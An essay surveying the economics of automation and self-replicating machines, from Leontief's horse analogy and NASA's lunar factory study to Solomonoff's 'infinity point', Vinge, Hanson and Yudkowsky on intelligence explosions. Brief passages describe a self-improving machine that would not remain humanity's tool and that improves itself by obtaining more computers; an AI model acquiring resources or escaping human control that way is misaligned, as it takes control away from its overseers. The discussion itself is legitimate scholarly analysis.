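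Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for a method of tracing how industries supply one another, thought that what happened to horses was a very good guide to what could happen to workers. He made the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He saw no more reason to assume that a displaced worker must find a job in another industry than that a displaced horse must. Lower wages could delay the replacement of workers by machines, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. But tractors kept improving, while rations could be cut only so far, and he thought the limit for human beings was "very sensitive indeed".

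This is the wage cap combined with a subsistence cost. A horse was worth no more to a farmer than the price of doing the same job by tractor, and keeping it cost at least the price of its feed. Farmers stopped keeping horses once the tractor could do the job for less than the cost of feed. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the American horse population in 1950 at 70% below its peak, and in 1960 at 85% below. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but that work was worth less than their feed.

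Leontief also warned against taking comfort from figures on output per worker. He gave the example of a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators that gradually installs automatic switchboards while the number of calls stays the same. Calls per operator keep rising, and become infinite when the last operator leaves. The operators' pay depends on their marginal product, which is heading for zero, but an observer who looked only at calls per operator would think they were becoming more valuable.

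Leontief thought employment statistics could also mislead. As people grow richer they spend more of their income on services, and this shift was creating service jobs while computers were destroying them. The shift has to slow once services make up most of the economy, and Leontief expected the job losses to appear in the statistics after that.

The effects of automation haven't shown up in unemployment so far. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that American unemployment was above 10% when Leontief published an article on the subject in *Scientific American* in September 1982, but later fell to 5.5% or lower in several periods. Pay inequality did grow, as he had feared. The decades from 1982 to 2016 test his timing more than his reasoning, because the horse comparison applies only to workers whose jobs machines can take over completely, and few machines could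 do that before 2016.

### What Samuelson proved

Simon's distinction between horses and workers helps explain Samuelson's 1988 defence of Ricardo against Wicksell. Wicksell had reasoned that displaced workers would accept lower pay and employers would rehire them, so no resources would be wasted and output could not fall.

An example of a farm shows where this goes wrong. (The numbers are illustrative and are not Samuelson's.) A hundred workers grow 1,500 bushels of grain a year. Each is paid 10 bushels, just enough to live on, and the landlord keeps the other 500 as rent. Then someone invents a robot that can do one worker's job for 9 bushels a year in upkeep.

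If the number of workers stays at a hundred, their pay falls to 9 bushels each and the landlord's rent rises to 600. Output is still 1,500 bushels, as Wicksell would have predicted. But people can't live on 9 bushels. If their numbers decline and robots replace them, the farm still grows 1,500 bushels, but 900 now go to maintaining the robots. The landlord gets the other 600, and there are no wages. In Ricardo's terms, the *net* product, which is rent plus interest, has risen from 500 to 600, while the *gross* product, which also includes wages, has fallen from 1,500 to 600.

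Samuelson proved that this can happen in a competitive market in which supply equals demand throughout, so it requires neither mistakes nor unemployment. His proof depends on the number of workers responding to pay, which Simon said was true of horses but not of people. The proof therefore doesn't refute Simon, but his distinction is less reassuring than he made it sound, because on the farm, if the population doesn't shrink, total output doesn't fall but every worker is poorer.

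### How many jobs robots could do in 1981

While Leontief was writing about horses, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Simon taught, were trying to count the jobs at risk. Ayres and Miller (1982), in *Robotics and the Conservation of Human Resources*, reported a survey that the university had sent in April 1981 to every member firm of the Robot Institute of America. It asked what percentage of the jobs in each occupation a robot could do. "Level I" robots were similar to those already on sale, and "Level II" robots were the next generation, which would have rudimentary sight or touch. Sixteen firms replied, and the researchers took a weighted average of their answers:

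| Occupation | Level I robots | Level II robots |
|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 44% | 66% |
| Welders and flame cutters | 27% | 49% |
| Machine operators | 20% | 50% |
| Inspectors | 13% | 35% |
| Assemblers | 10% | 30% |

Ayres and Miller then applied the results to official employment figures. The metalworking industries, which had 90% of robot users, employed nearly 5 million workers in the three most suitable groups: metalworking craft workers, semi-skilled machine operators and labourers. Level I robots could in theory replace 16% of them, or about 800,000 people, and Level II robots 40%, or nearly 2 million. Including similar jobs in the rest of manufacturing raised the totals to about 1.5 million and 4 million, out of 10.4 million workers. They expected the change to take at least twenty years, and thought robots could conceivably replace almost all machine operatives in manufacturing,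 about 8% of the American workforce, by about 2010.

These numbers are rough. The firms disagreed widely, with estimates for welders and Level II robots ranging from 10% to 90%, and sixteen firms with an interest in robots may not have been typical of manufacturing. The survey also covered only what robots could do, not whether using them would save money. Ayres and Miller knew that published work on robots already compared a robot's yearly cost with the full cost of hourly labour, which is the test behind the wage cap. They added that economic growth might make up for some of the lost jobs.

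Ayres and Miller proposed a massive training programme modelled on the GI Bill, which paid for American veterans' education after the Second World War. Retraining makes sense if robots take over some occupations and leave others short of people, and they thought that skilled workers who could maintain and supervise machines were already scarce. It is much less useful if the next generation of robots can do the new jobs too.

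### Nilsson on separating income from jobs

Nils Nilsson, who led artificial intelligence research at the California institute SRI International, assumed that machines would eventually be able to do the new jobs too. In a 1984 article, *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, he argued that artificial intelligence would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present job. In his view, they feared it instead because they depend on jobs both financially and psychologically.

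Nilsson answered the common argument that technology creates more jobs than it destroys. He accepted that artificial intelligence might well create more *work*, but said machines could do that work too, so it need not mean more jobs for people.

His distinction applies to all the usual versions of the argument. Somebody has to build and repair the robots, but other robots may be able to do it. Machines may also produce whatever customers buy with the money they save on cheaper goods, as well as any entirely new products. Each version shows that demand will grow, as Simon had told Heilbroner, but depends on the assumption that people will be the cheapest way to meet it.

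If a machine can do a job for less than a person's wage, keeping everyone employed means either paying people more than the machine would cost or letting their pay fall to that level. Nilsson proposed separating income from employment, so that people would not need a job to have enough to live on. Leontief had reached a similar conclusion. He wanted to share out the remaining work through shorter hours, longer holidays and earlier retirement, but he warned employers against raising hourly pay to compensate, because this would encourage them to install machines faster. The extra income would have to come from outside wages, as social security and unemployment insurance payments already did.

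Income could also come from owning the machines. Conversable Economist quotes Leontief's description of a prosperous Iowa farm, where a family had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses and simple tools. Fifty years later they had expensive machinery and worked much less. Their earnings from labour were probably not much higher and may even have been lower, but the return on their equipment more than made up for it. Similarly, a worker whose pay the $400,000 machine has cut from $40,000 to $20,000 gets the lost $20,000 back by owning one.

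Most workers don't have $400,000. Conversable Economist points out that Leontief's family were also lucky, since about nine in ten of their neighbours had left farming over the same period. James Albus had already proposed a way to give every citizen an ownership share in automated industry.

### Which machines each argument fits

Simon's argument about wages works best when machines do part of a job, or whole jobs in some occupations, while production as a whole still needs people. Leontief thought this fairly described the nineteenth century. In *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (Leontief 1983), he wrote that competitive markets had distributed income well in that period only because its technology had strengthened the role of labour. Steam engines replaced muscle and created a demand for people who could think about what the engines were doing.

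At the stage that Ayres and Miller described, average pay can keep rising while the pay of welders and painters reaches the cap. Caselli and Manning's model can represent this, but Simon's can't because it has only one kind of worker. Retraining is most useful at this stage, when some occupations are still short of workers.

The horse comparison, and Nilsson's reply about new work, apply fully only when machines can do any job for less than it costs a person to live. Leontief didn't expect machines to go quite that far, because he thought creative imagination was the one human faculty they seemed unable to replace. Simon's argument would then still apply to some human labour. But Leontief added that only a relatively small number of outstanding people have the kind of imagination that others will pay for. If he was right, very few workers would supply the scarce labour that earns the gains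 from progress.

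## NASA's design for a factory that copies itself

Simon's argument about wages fails once capital can produce more capital without workers. For that to happen, machines would have to build complete copies of themselves, which many people thought impossible even in principle. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s and early 1950s that it was possible, and in 1980 a NASA study group tried to design a factory that could copy itself.

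### Von Neumann's proof

One objection was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as a car plant makes cars but cars can't make a car plant. Another was that a machine would need a full description of itself to build a copy. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on for ever.

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, explain how von Neumann solved this problem by using one set of instructions twice. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. It follows the tape to pick up parts, put back the wrong ones and join the right ones into a second machine with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape has to describe only the machine, because the machine can copy the tape without a description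 of it. Cells reproduce in much the same way, following the instructions in their DNA to make proteins and also copying the DNA.

This sketch was too informal to convince a determined sceptic, so von Neumann also worked out a mathematical version. It uses a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and a square's next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern of squares that could extend an arm into an empty part of the grid and build any passive pattern its instructions described, including a copy of itself.

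The proof settles the logical question but leaves out manufacturing, because the sea supplies finished parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot surrounded by identical robots that each lack only a fuse. It can "reproduce" by inserting a fuse, but whoever built the other robots did nearly all the work. The economic value of a self-copying machine therefore depends on how much of each copy it makes itself.

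### A 100-tonne seed

NASA took up the idea largely because of its administrator, Robert Frosch. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1979 working group that considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of machinery and an investment of about $1 billion. An ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while one that copied itself first would need less than 20. The leaders of the 1980 summer study had quietly decided to avoid the subject because it was too controversial, but Frosch visited and insisted on it. Four participants then formed a team to study it.

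The team's best-known design starts with a "seed" that lands on the Moon and unpacks itself over a year. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs 120 metres across. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil to chemical plants, which use acid to extract metals and other materials. Another section of the factory casts the materials into parts and trims them with lasers, and assembly robots turn the parts into machines. A canopy of solar cells supplies the power.

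| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Radio navigation network | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6–7 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The team assumed that the factory would copy itself in one year, then estimated how much equipment it would need to make 100 tonnes of components in that time. Estimates of the total ranged from below 100 tonnes to above it, which suggests that the assumption was not absurd. But the estimates for the section that makes parts differ by a factor of about 150, so the result is weak evidence that a real factory could copy itself in a year.

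### Growth from capital alone

If machines need only machines and raw materials to reproduce, output grows in proportion to capital, without the diminishing returns that a fixed workforce causes. The growth rate is

g = s/T − d

where T is the copying time in years, s the share of output that goes into new factories and d the share of factories that wear out each year. If T is one year, everything goes into copying and nothing wears out, the number of factories doubles every year and one factory becomes 1,024 in ten years. If half the output goes to customers and a tenth of the factories wear out each year, growth is 40% and doubling takes about two years.

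Freitas and Gilbreath projected that the lunar factory could produce about four billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly as much as all human industry at the time. This projection is generous in two ways. The 18 years are working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. The projection also assumes that all the factories cooperate on each new one, so that a thousand factories can build the next in a thousandth of a year. By the tenth working year, more than 12,000 factories would have to turn raw soil into a working factory in 43 minutes.

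If each factory builds its own copy, the same table gives 13 million tonnes a year after 18 working years, less than 0.5 per cent of the faster projection. That is still a huge output from 100 tonnes of machinery, but reaching it would take 36 years from landing.

### Closure and the parts from Earth

*Closure* is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-copying factory can make. The team wanted a factory that could eventually reach 100%, but thought 90–95% might be more economical at first. It cited estimates of 90–96% from studies of other space factories. Light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth as "vitamin parts".

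Reaching full closure is difficult because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. If each part on the list requires half a new part on average, the list doubles in length. At nine-tenths of a new part, the list grows tenfold, and at one or more it never ends. Earth's industry as a whole can evidently make all its own machines with people's help, but Freitas and Gilbreath did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

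Raw materials pose a similar problem. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. A design using 18 chemical elements needed 45 kilograms, while one using the 84 elements found in American industry needed 2,984. Both could get more than 90% of their materials from 14 kilograms or less, so most of the digging would be for small amounts of rare elements.

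Percentages by mass can make a factory sound more self-sufficient than it is. The central computer is only about 2% of the seed, so a factory with 96% closure might be unable to make any of its own chips.

Even a small shortfall eventually limits growth. If 4% of each 100-tonne factory has to come from Earth, a thousand new factories need 4,000 tonnes of imports. Suppose that rockets can deliver 100 tonnes a year, as much as the original seed. The number of factories doubles every year until the imports run short, and then rises by the same number each year:

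| Closure | Imports per new factory | Most new factories per year | Factories after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 | 76 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 25 | 157 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 | 428 |
| 100% | None | No limit | 1,024 |

Imports are still worth having, because at 96% closure each tonne from Earth yields 25 tonnes of factory. But in the long run the number of factories can grow no faster than the supply of imported parts. If deliveries increase by 3% a year, the number of factories will eventually grow by only 3% a year, however quickly each could copy itself. The imported parts complement the factories, so whoever makes the parts can charge a high price.

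Human supervision can be a bottleneck in the same way. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested that workers on Earth might operate the lunar machines by remote control. If every factory needs 50 operators, a thousand factories need 50,000. Growth then depends on the supply of workers again, and their pay should rise with the number of factories, as Simon expected.

*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes a gradual way to remove these bottlenecks. It would require landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would make only some of their own parts, under remote control from Earth. Successive generations would make more of their parts and operate more independently, until they needed no imports or operators.

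### Would the factory make money?

Freitas and Gilbreath estimated how long investors would wait for their money once the factory started selling its output. They assumed that it would first spend 20 years growing a thousandfold. If the original investment is X and the seed's yearly output is worth a fraction α of that, the enlarged factory earns 1,000αX a year. Meanwhile, interest at rate i has turned the investment into a debt of X(1 + i)^20. The time needed to repay it, in years, is

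(1 + i)^20 / 1,000α

If α is one and interest is 10%, repayment takes about two and a half days. If output is worth a hundredth as much, it takes eight months. At 50% interest, these times rise to about three years and 330 years. Growing a thousandfold in 20 years means growing by 41% a year, so at any higher interest rate the debt grows faster than the factory.

The calculation assumes that prices don't fall as output rises, but there would probably be too few buyers for all the lunar machinery the enlarged factory could make. Using the 1979 working group's figure of $1 billion for the investment, setting α at one means that the seed's yearly output of 100 tonnes sells for $10 million a tonne. At that price, the enlarged factory would earn $1 trillion a year, about a third of America's national output in 1980.

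Freitas and Gilbreath recognised that a flood of goods would drive down prices and profits. They illustrated the problem with Edward F. Moore's 1956 proposal for artificial sea plants, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes as the first known suggestion for a practical use of self-copying machines. The plants would float, extract materials from the water and multiply. If they collected gold, it would soon be so plentiful that it was worth very little. Fresh water would be a better product, because people need it in great quantities.

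The team expected automated industry on Earth to cause severe economic disruption and an "excruciatingly painful" transition. It hoped that expansion into space would create new occupations for people, but did not explain why employers there would hire people if machines could do the work. NASA never built the factory. Frosch left when the presidential administration changed in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that the new leadership chose not to fund the plan.

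### Lackner and Wendt's desert machines

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt revived the idea in 1995 in *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*, but for deserts on Earth. They wanted to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a scale that would be unaffordable if people had to buy the machinery. Their colony would consist of solar panels and small robots called *auxons*, each specialised in a task such as digging, carrying, making parts or assembling them. It would get its energy and materials from sunlight, air and ordinary dirt.

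Lackner and Wendt tried to avoid rare materials by building most of the system from common elements. Industry usually makes aluminium using a fluoride, which is scarce in dirt. Lackner and Wendt proposed using carbon and silicon instead to strip the oxygen from metal ores at up to 2,300°C, and recycling both. This takes a lot of energy, but the colony would not have to dig up far more dirt than it used.

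Freitas and Merkle put the colony's doubling time at three to six months. They point out that Lackner and Wendt showed how the chemical process could supply its own ingredients but did not list the materials for the robots, furnaces and chip-making equipment. The design therefore doesn't establish full closure. Hot hydrogen might also leak from the furnaces and explode.

The exact doubling time greatly affects how large a colony can grow in a decade. Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself* that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. But those twenty doublings would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of North America. Covering the continent in that time would require a doubling time of under four months, which is still within Lackner and Wendt's range.

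Bass puts the development cost at $1 billion to $100 billion. A colony of a million square kilometres, about 4% of North America, would generate 25 times the world's electricity output at the time. People could stop its growth by sending a radio signal to shut down the solar panels. Otherwise it would run out of land suddenly, because a colony that doubles every six months and covers 1% of its site will fill the rest in less than three and a half years.

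### Recent estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Recent forecasts usually start from existing industry instead of a single seed. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. At first, artificial intelligence directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers. With roughly today's physical technology, their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, extremely small machines build things atom by atom and multiply much faster. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent them.

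Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could double its output, and also arrives at roughly one year. This is better evidence than NASA's assumed copying time because it starts from factories that exist. But those factories employ people, so the estimate still depends on robots being able to replace them.

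Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* looks at current production, which is growing much more slowly:

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath | Lunar factories, each building its own copy | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years |
| Lackner and Wendt | Desert solar panels and robots | 3–6 months |
| Binder | Output of a fully automated economy | About 1 year |
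| Davidson and MacAskill | The physical economy, in the fastest case | About 1 week |
| Epoch AI | Yearly robot production today | About 3 years |

The faster figures could still be right despite the three-year one, because today's robots are still built by people, and manufacturers make only as many as they expect to sell. But much would have to change to reach them.

Epoch AI also expects delays while companies build new factories. Suppose each factory makes a copy every year, but the copy needs another year of installation and testing before it can start work. After ten years, one factory would have become 89 working factories, compared with 1,024 without the delay, and the doubling time would be about 17 months instead of 12.

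Some parts are scarce too. Humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Epoch AI estimates that the present supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times current output. Robot production that doubled every year would reach that limit in about five years, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Reducers need not hold back growth for long if robots can build and run the reducer factories as well. If that work still needs skilled people, the robots will depend on outside supplies of reducers, as NASA's team expected its factory to depend on imported ball bearings.

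Routine factory work may also be harder to automate than it looks. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* who had worked in manufacturing wrote that machine shops still need people to change worn cutting tools and pull out tangles of metal shavings. This is one person's experience, but a list of a factory's main machines could easily leave out such jobs. If robots could do 96% of the work, people would still have to do the rest, and the number of people available would limit how many factories could run.

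## Ray Solomonoff's calculation of machines speeding up their own research

NASA's lunar factory would have kept building the same machines, so at best the number of factories would have doubled at regular intervals. Machines that also did research could make each interval shorter than the last. Good had predicted that this would lead to an intelligence explosion but never calculated how long one would take. Ray Solomonoff produced a timetable in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He had studied physics and spent most of his career on the theory of how machines can generalise from data.

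He described seven milestones:

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, the start of modern research on artificial intelligence | Already past |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps only 5 to 10 years after B |
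| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | The same |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after computers become cheap enough |

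Solomonoff thought Milestone B was the main bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory. Many of the best graduate students had left to build expert systems, which applied a specialist's knowledge to a narrow subject and were selling well at the time. The person who transcribed the paper and put it online added up the ranges and got a date between 2022 and 2076 for Milestone G.

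The later milestones depend on the price of computing. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and that the price halved every four years. By 2025 the same hardware would cost about $10,000. At most several thousand people were responsible for advances in computer science, so he took 10,000 machines as their equivalent. Those machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 but $100 million in 2025. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its owners could cheaply copy the contents of its memory into the rest.

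### The infinity point

Solomonoff used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, when the community is entirely human. R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

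The first equation adds machines faster as computing gets cheaper. The second makes computing improve at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

The c² appears because more researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing makes it possible to buy more researchers. The squared term makes c reach infinity at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

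In his main example, people start spending $10 million a year in 2025, when a full set of 10,000 machines costs $100 million, so R is 0.1. The equation then gives:

| Size of the community (people = 1) | Years from the start | Time for computing costs to halve | Price of one machine researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years | $10,000 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years | $2,800 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months | $115 |
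| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks | $1.15 |
| Infinite | 11.0 | | |

This puts the infinity point in 2036. The wait is 4.5 years if spending is $100 million a year and 21.4 years if it is $1 million. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the infinity point by only about 17 years because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime. Solomonoff printed slightly longer times, such as 11.11 years for the main example.

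A simpler version shows why the total time is finite. Suppose machines do all the research, and all of them become twice as fast whenever the technology doubles. If the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, the third takes one and the fourth takes six months. The total stays under eight years, however many doublings there are. Progress accelerates less sharply in Solomonoff's equation because old machines keep their old speed. Near the infinity point, each doubling of computing power per dollar takes about 70% as long as the one before.

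Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations are breaking down. He thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely, and that this was enough for Milestone G. Even so, the equation requires half a million new machines in the six weeks before the community reaches a hundred times its original size. It leaves out the time people or robots would need to build factories and test designs. He admitted that the price of computing had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He could see several more coming, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

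In an afterword, Solomonoff revised two of his estimates. The hardware for one human-level machine might cost three to ten times as much as he had guessed, which would delay the machine by 6 to 13 years at the rate of progress he assumed. But machines matching the whole community might need far less hardware than 10,000 separate brains, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas in full detail, while scientists have to put theirs into words.

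Solomonoff wrote little about jobs, beyond predicting that artificial intelligence would eventually cost less than human intelligence. He worried more about the pace of invention. A scientific community enlarged a hundredfold could produce a century of discoveries in a year, and he imagined people having to absorb relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers all at once. He hoped that the machines would explain their inventions and predict the social effects. But public predictions can change what people do, so the machines might have to choose between several forecasts, each of which would come true if announced.

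### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the name "singularity" for this kind of runaway. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

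The dates rest largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge relied on Good for what would follow, quoting his last-invention argument at length. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not remain humanity's tool. Vinge also described routes that Good's definition leaves out. Large computer networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the human brain, or people might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman. He expected this last route to be much easier than building an intelligent machine from scratch.

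Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached. He thought truly productive work was already being done by "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. In his view, governments could not prevent this by law, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage that somebody else would take.

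His paper has no equation, but it describes how the runaway might fail to start. If brains turned out far more powerful than most researchers thought, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. There would be a golden age of powerful but unintelligent machines, and then progress would end. Solomonoff's equation excludes this outcome because he assumed that a fixed number of researchers can keep halving the price of computing every four years.

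### Hanson and the world's worst investment

Even if computing improved explosively, the rest of the economy might not. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, noted that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled only about every 35 years. He asked what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing.

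Hanson argued that a technology would have to raise the return on the *marginal* investment to raise the general rate of return. The marginal investment is the worst project anywhere in the world that investors still think worth funding. Investors start with the best projects and work down the list until the return is just enough to persuade people to save. That minimum, which Hanson put at about 5% a year, depends mainly on how impatient people are and how much richer they expect to become. A technology that makes a few projects extremely profitable doesn't change the bottom of the list, so it may not affect the general rate of return.

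Hanson argued that competition uses up most of the extra profit from the profitable projects, so they speed up growth less than they might seem to. For example, Microsoft's control of the main PC operating system gave it many attractive investments in the 1990s. But its rivals had earlier been free to compete for that control, and the prospect of those profits made all the firms try harder and start earlier. If each firm enters a market as soon as it expects an ordinary return, the average project earns roughly an ordinary return.

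The paper's appendix turns this into a formula for the growth of the world economy:

growth = s × (p − n)/(i − s)

Here s is the share of the world's capital, including people's skills, that goes into making more capital. Impatience, p, is 3% a year, and population growth, n, is 1.4%. The last term, i, is the share of a project's benefits that goes to its investors, since other people can often copy an invention. Hanson somewhat arbitrarily set it at a half. With these values:

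| Share of capital making more capital | Full return on the marginal project | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 10% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 45% | 32% | 14% | 5 years |
| 48% | 80% | 38% | 2 years |
| 49% | 160% | 78% | Under 1 year |

For the economy to grow as fast as computing did, even the least profitable shop, road or training course that anyone funds would have to return 80%. Bottlenecks make this hard. Hanson noted that generating electricity for free would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what customers pay is for delivery. Cheaper computers likewise help less if it still takes years to train professionals who understand both computing and the business that wants to use it.

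Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to cause very fast growth quickly, but that all new technologies together might eventually. The share of capital used to make more capital had risen steadily for two centuries, and if it continued to rise, fast growth could begin around 2150. That date is uncertain because it depends on extending a trend from four data points and on a guess about i.

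Readers found this hard to reconcile with Hanson's 1994 essay, which forecast an economy transformed by uploads. In *Singularity*, a mailing-list post from September 1998, Hanson (1998) explained that he had never said a singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters had not defined it or made a coherent argument for it. In March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) introduced a revised version of a 1998 paper on the history of growth and said it basically predicted a singularity within the next century. Hal Finney, a member of the same circle, was still asking in 2004 how a single technology such as uploads could do what the 1998 paper had called unlikely.

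*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson 2004), the essay Finney was forwarding, contains most of the answer. It notes that people spend only a small fraction of their budgets on land and energy, while about 70% of the world's income pays for human labour. If energy makes up 5% of a project's costs, free energy would save only that 5%, whereas free labour would save about 70%. Nearly every project uses labour, including the worst one on the list, so machine labour could meet the condition that Hanson thought other technologies would fail.

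This resolves the contradiction only for machines that can do almost every kind of work. A machine that could do only computer science would satisfy Solomonoff's equation, but most investment projects would still have to wait for people.

### When research speeds itself up

Solomonoff also assumed that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research as the last. Charles Jones, an economist, wrote down a more general formula in 1995 that lets this vary:

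dA/dt = θ × A^φ × S^λ

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a fixed research team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, each further one percent improvement takes more work. The exponent λ measures how much a larger team helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Together the two exponents determine the *returns to research*, which is how much technology improves when research effort rises by a given proportion.

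If human researchers stay fixed in number and φ is below 1, progress slows down, as in Vinge's golden age. But suppose machines do the research and better technology increases their number or speed in proportion, so that S is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), and growth accelerates without limit only if φ + λ exceeds 1:

| φ + λ | Successive doubling times | Time for ten doublings |
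|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years, 2 years, 1 year... | 8 years |
| 1 | 4 years, 4 years, 4 years... | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years, 5.7 years, 8 years... | 300 years |

The first row follows from Solomonoff's assumption that both exponents are 1, and his afterword implies that λ could be even higher for machines. In the last row, progress slows down even though machines do all the research, so replacing every human researcher does not guarantee an explosion.

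Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, proved that if machines produce all goods but technology improves at its usual steady rate, growth keeps getting faster but output stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, technology can become infinite at a definite date, as in Solomonoff's equation. In their version λ is 1 and the stock of machines grows in step with technology, so this happens whenever φ is above zero. It can happen even if people still do some of the work, if the returns to research and investment are high enough.

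The three economists also proved a result that favours Hanson's view. If production or research requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, unlimited progress in most of them raises output only up to a ceiling, which depends on the tasks that machines can't do. Their theorems show what follows from different values of the exponents and different degrees of automation, but the values have to come from evidence.

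In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) analyzed the same problem in terms of what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. He compared a machine that uses its intelligence to improve itself with the first nuclear reactor, built under Enrico Fermi in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produced k new ones on average, so the reaction would die out if k was below 1 and grow if k was above 1.

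Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing, and the machine's improvements soon peter out. In "combustion", machines contribute to the economy much as additional clever people would, and growth speeds up gradually. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", a machine improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or obtaining more computers. Yudkowsky favoured the explosion, partly because people could never reinvest the gains from science in bigger or faster brains, so past growth might be a poor guide to what machines could do.

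The condition φ + λ > 1 determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on θ and on how long each improvement takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged at once, the same k would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Similarly, rewriting software is quicker than building chip factories, even if both eventually bring the same return.

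### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) collected the best-known evidence on φ in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was growing no faster.

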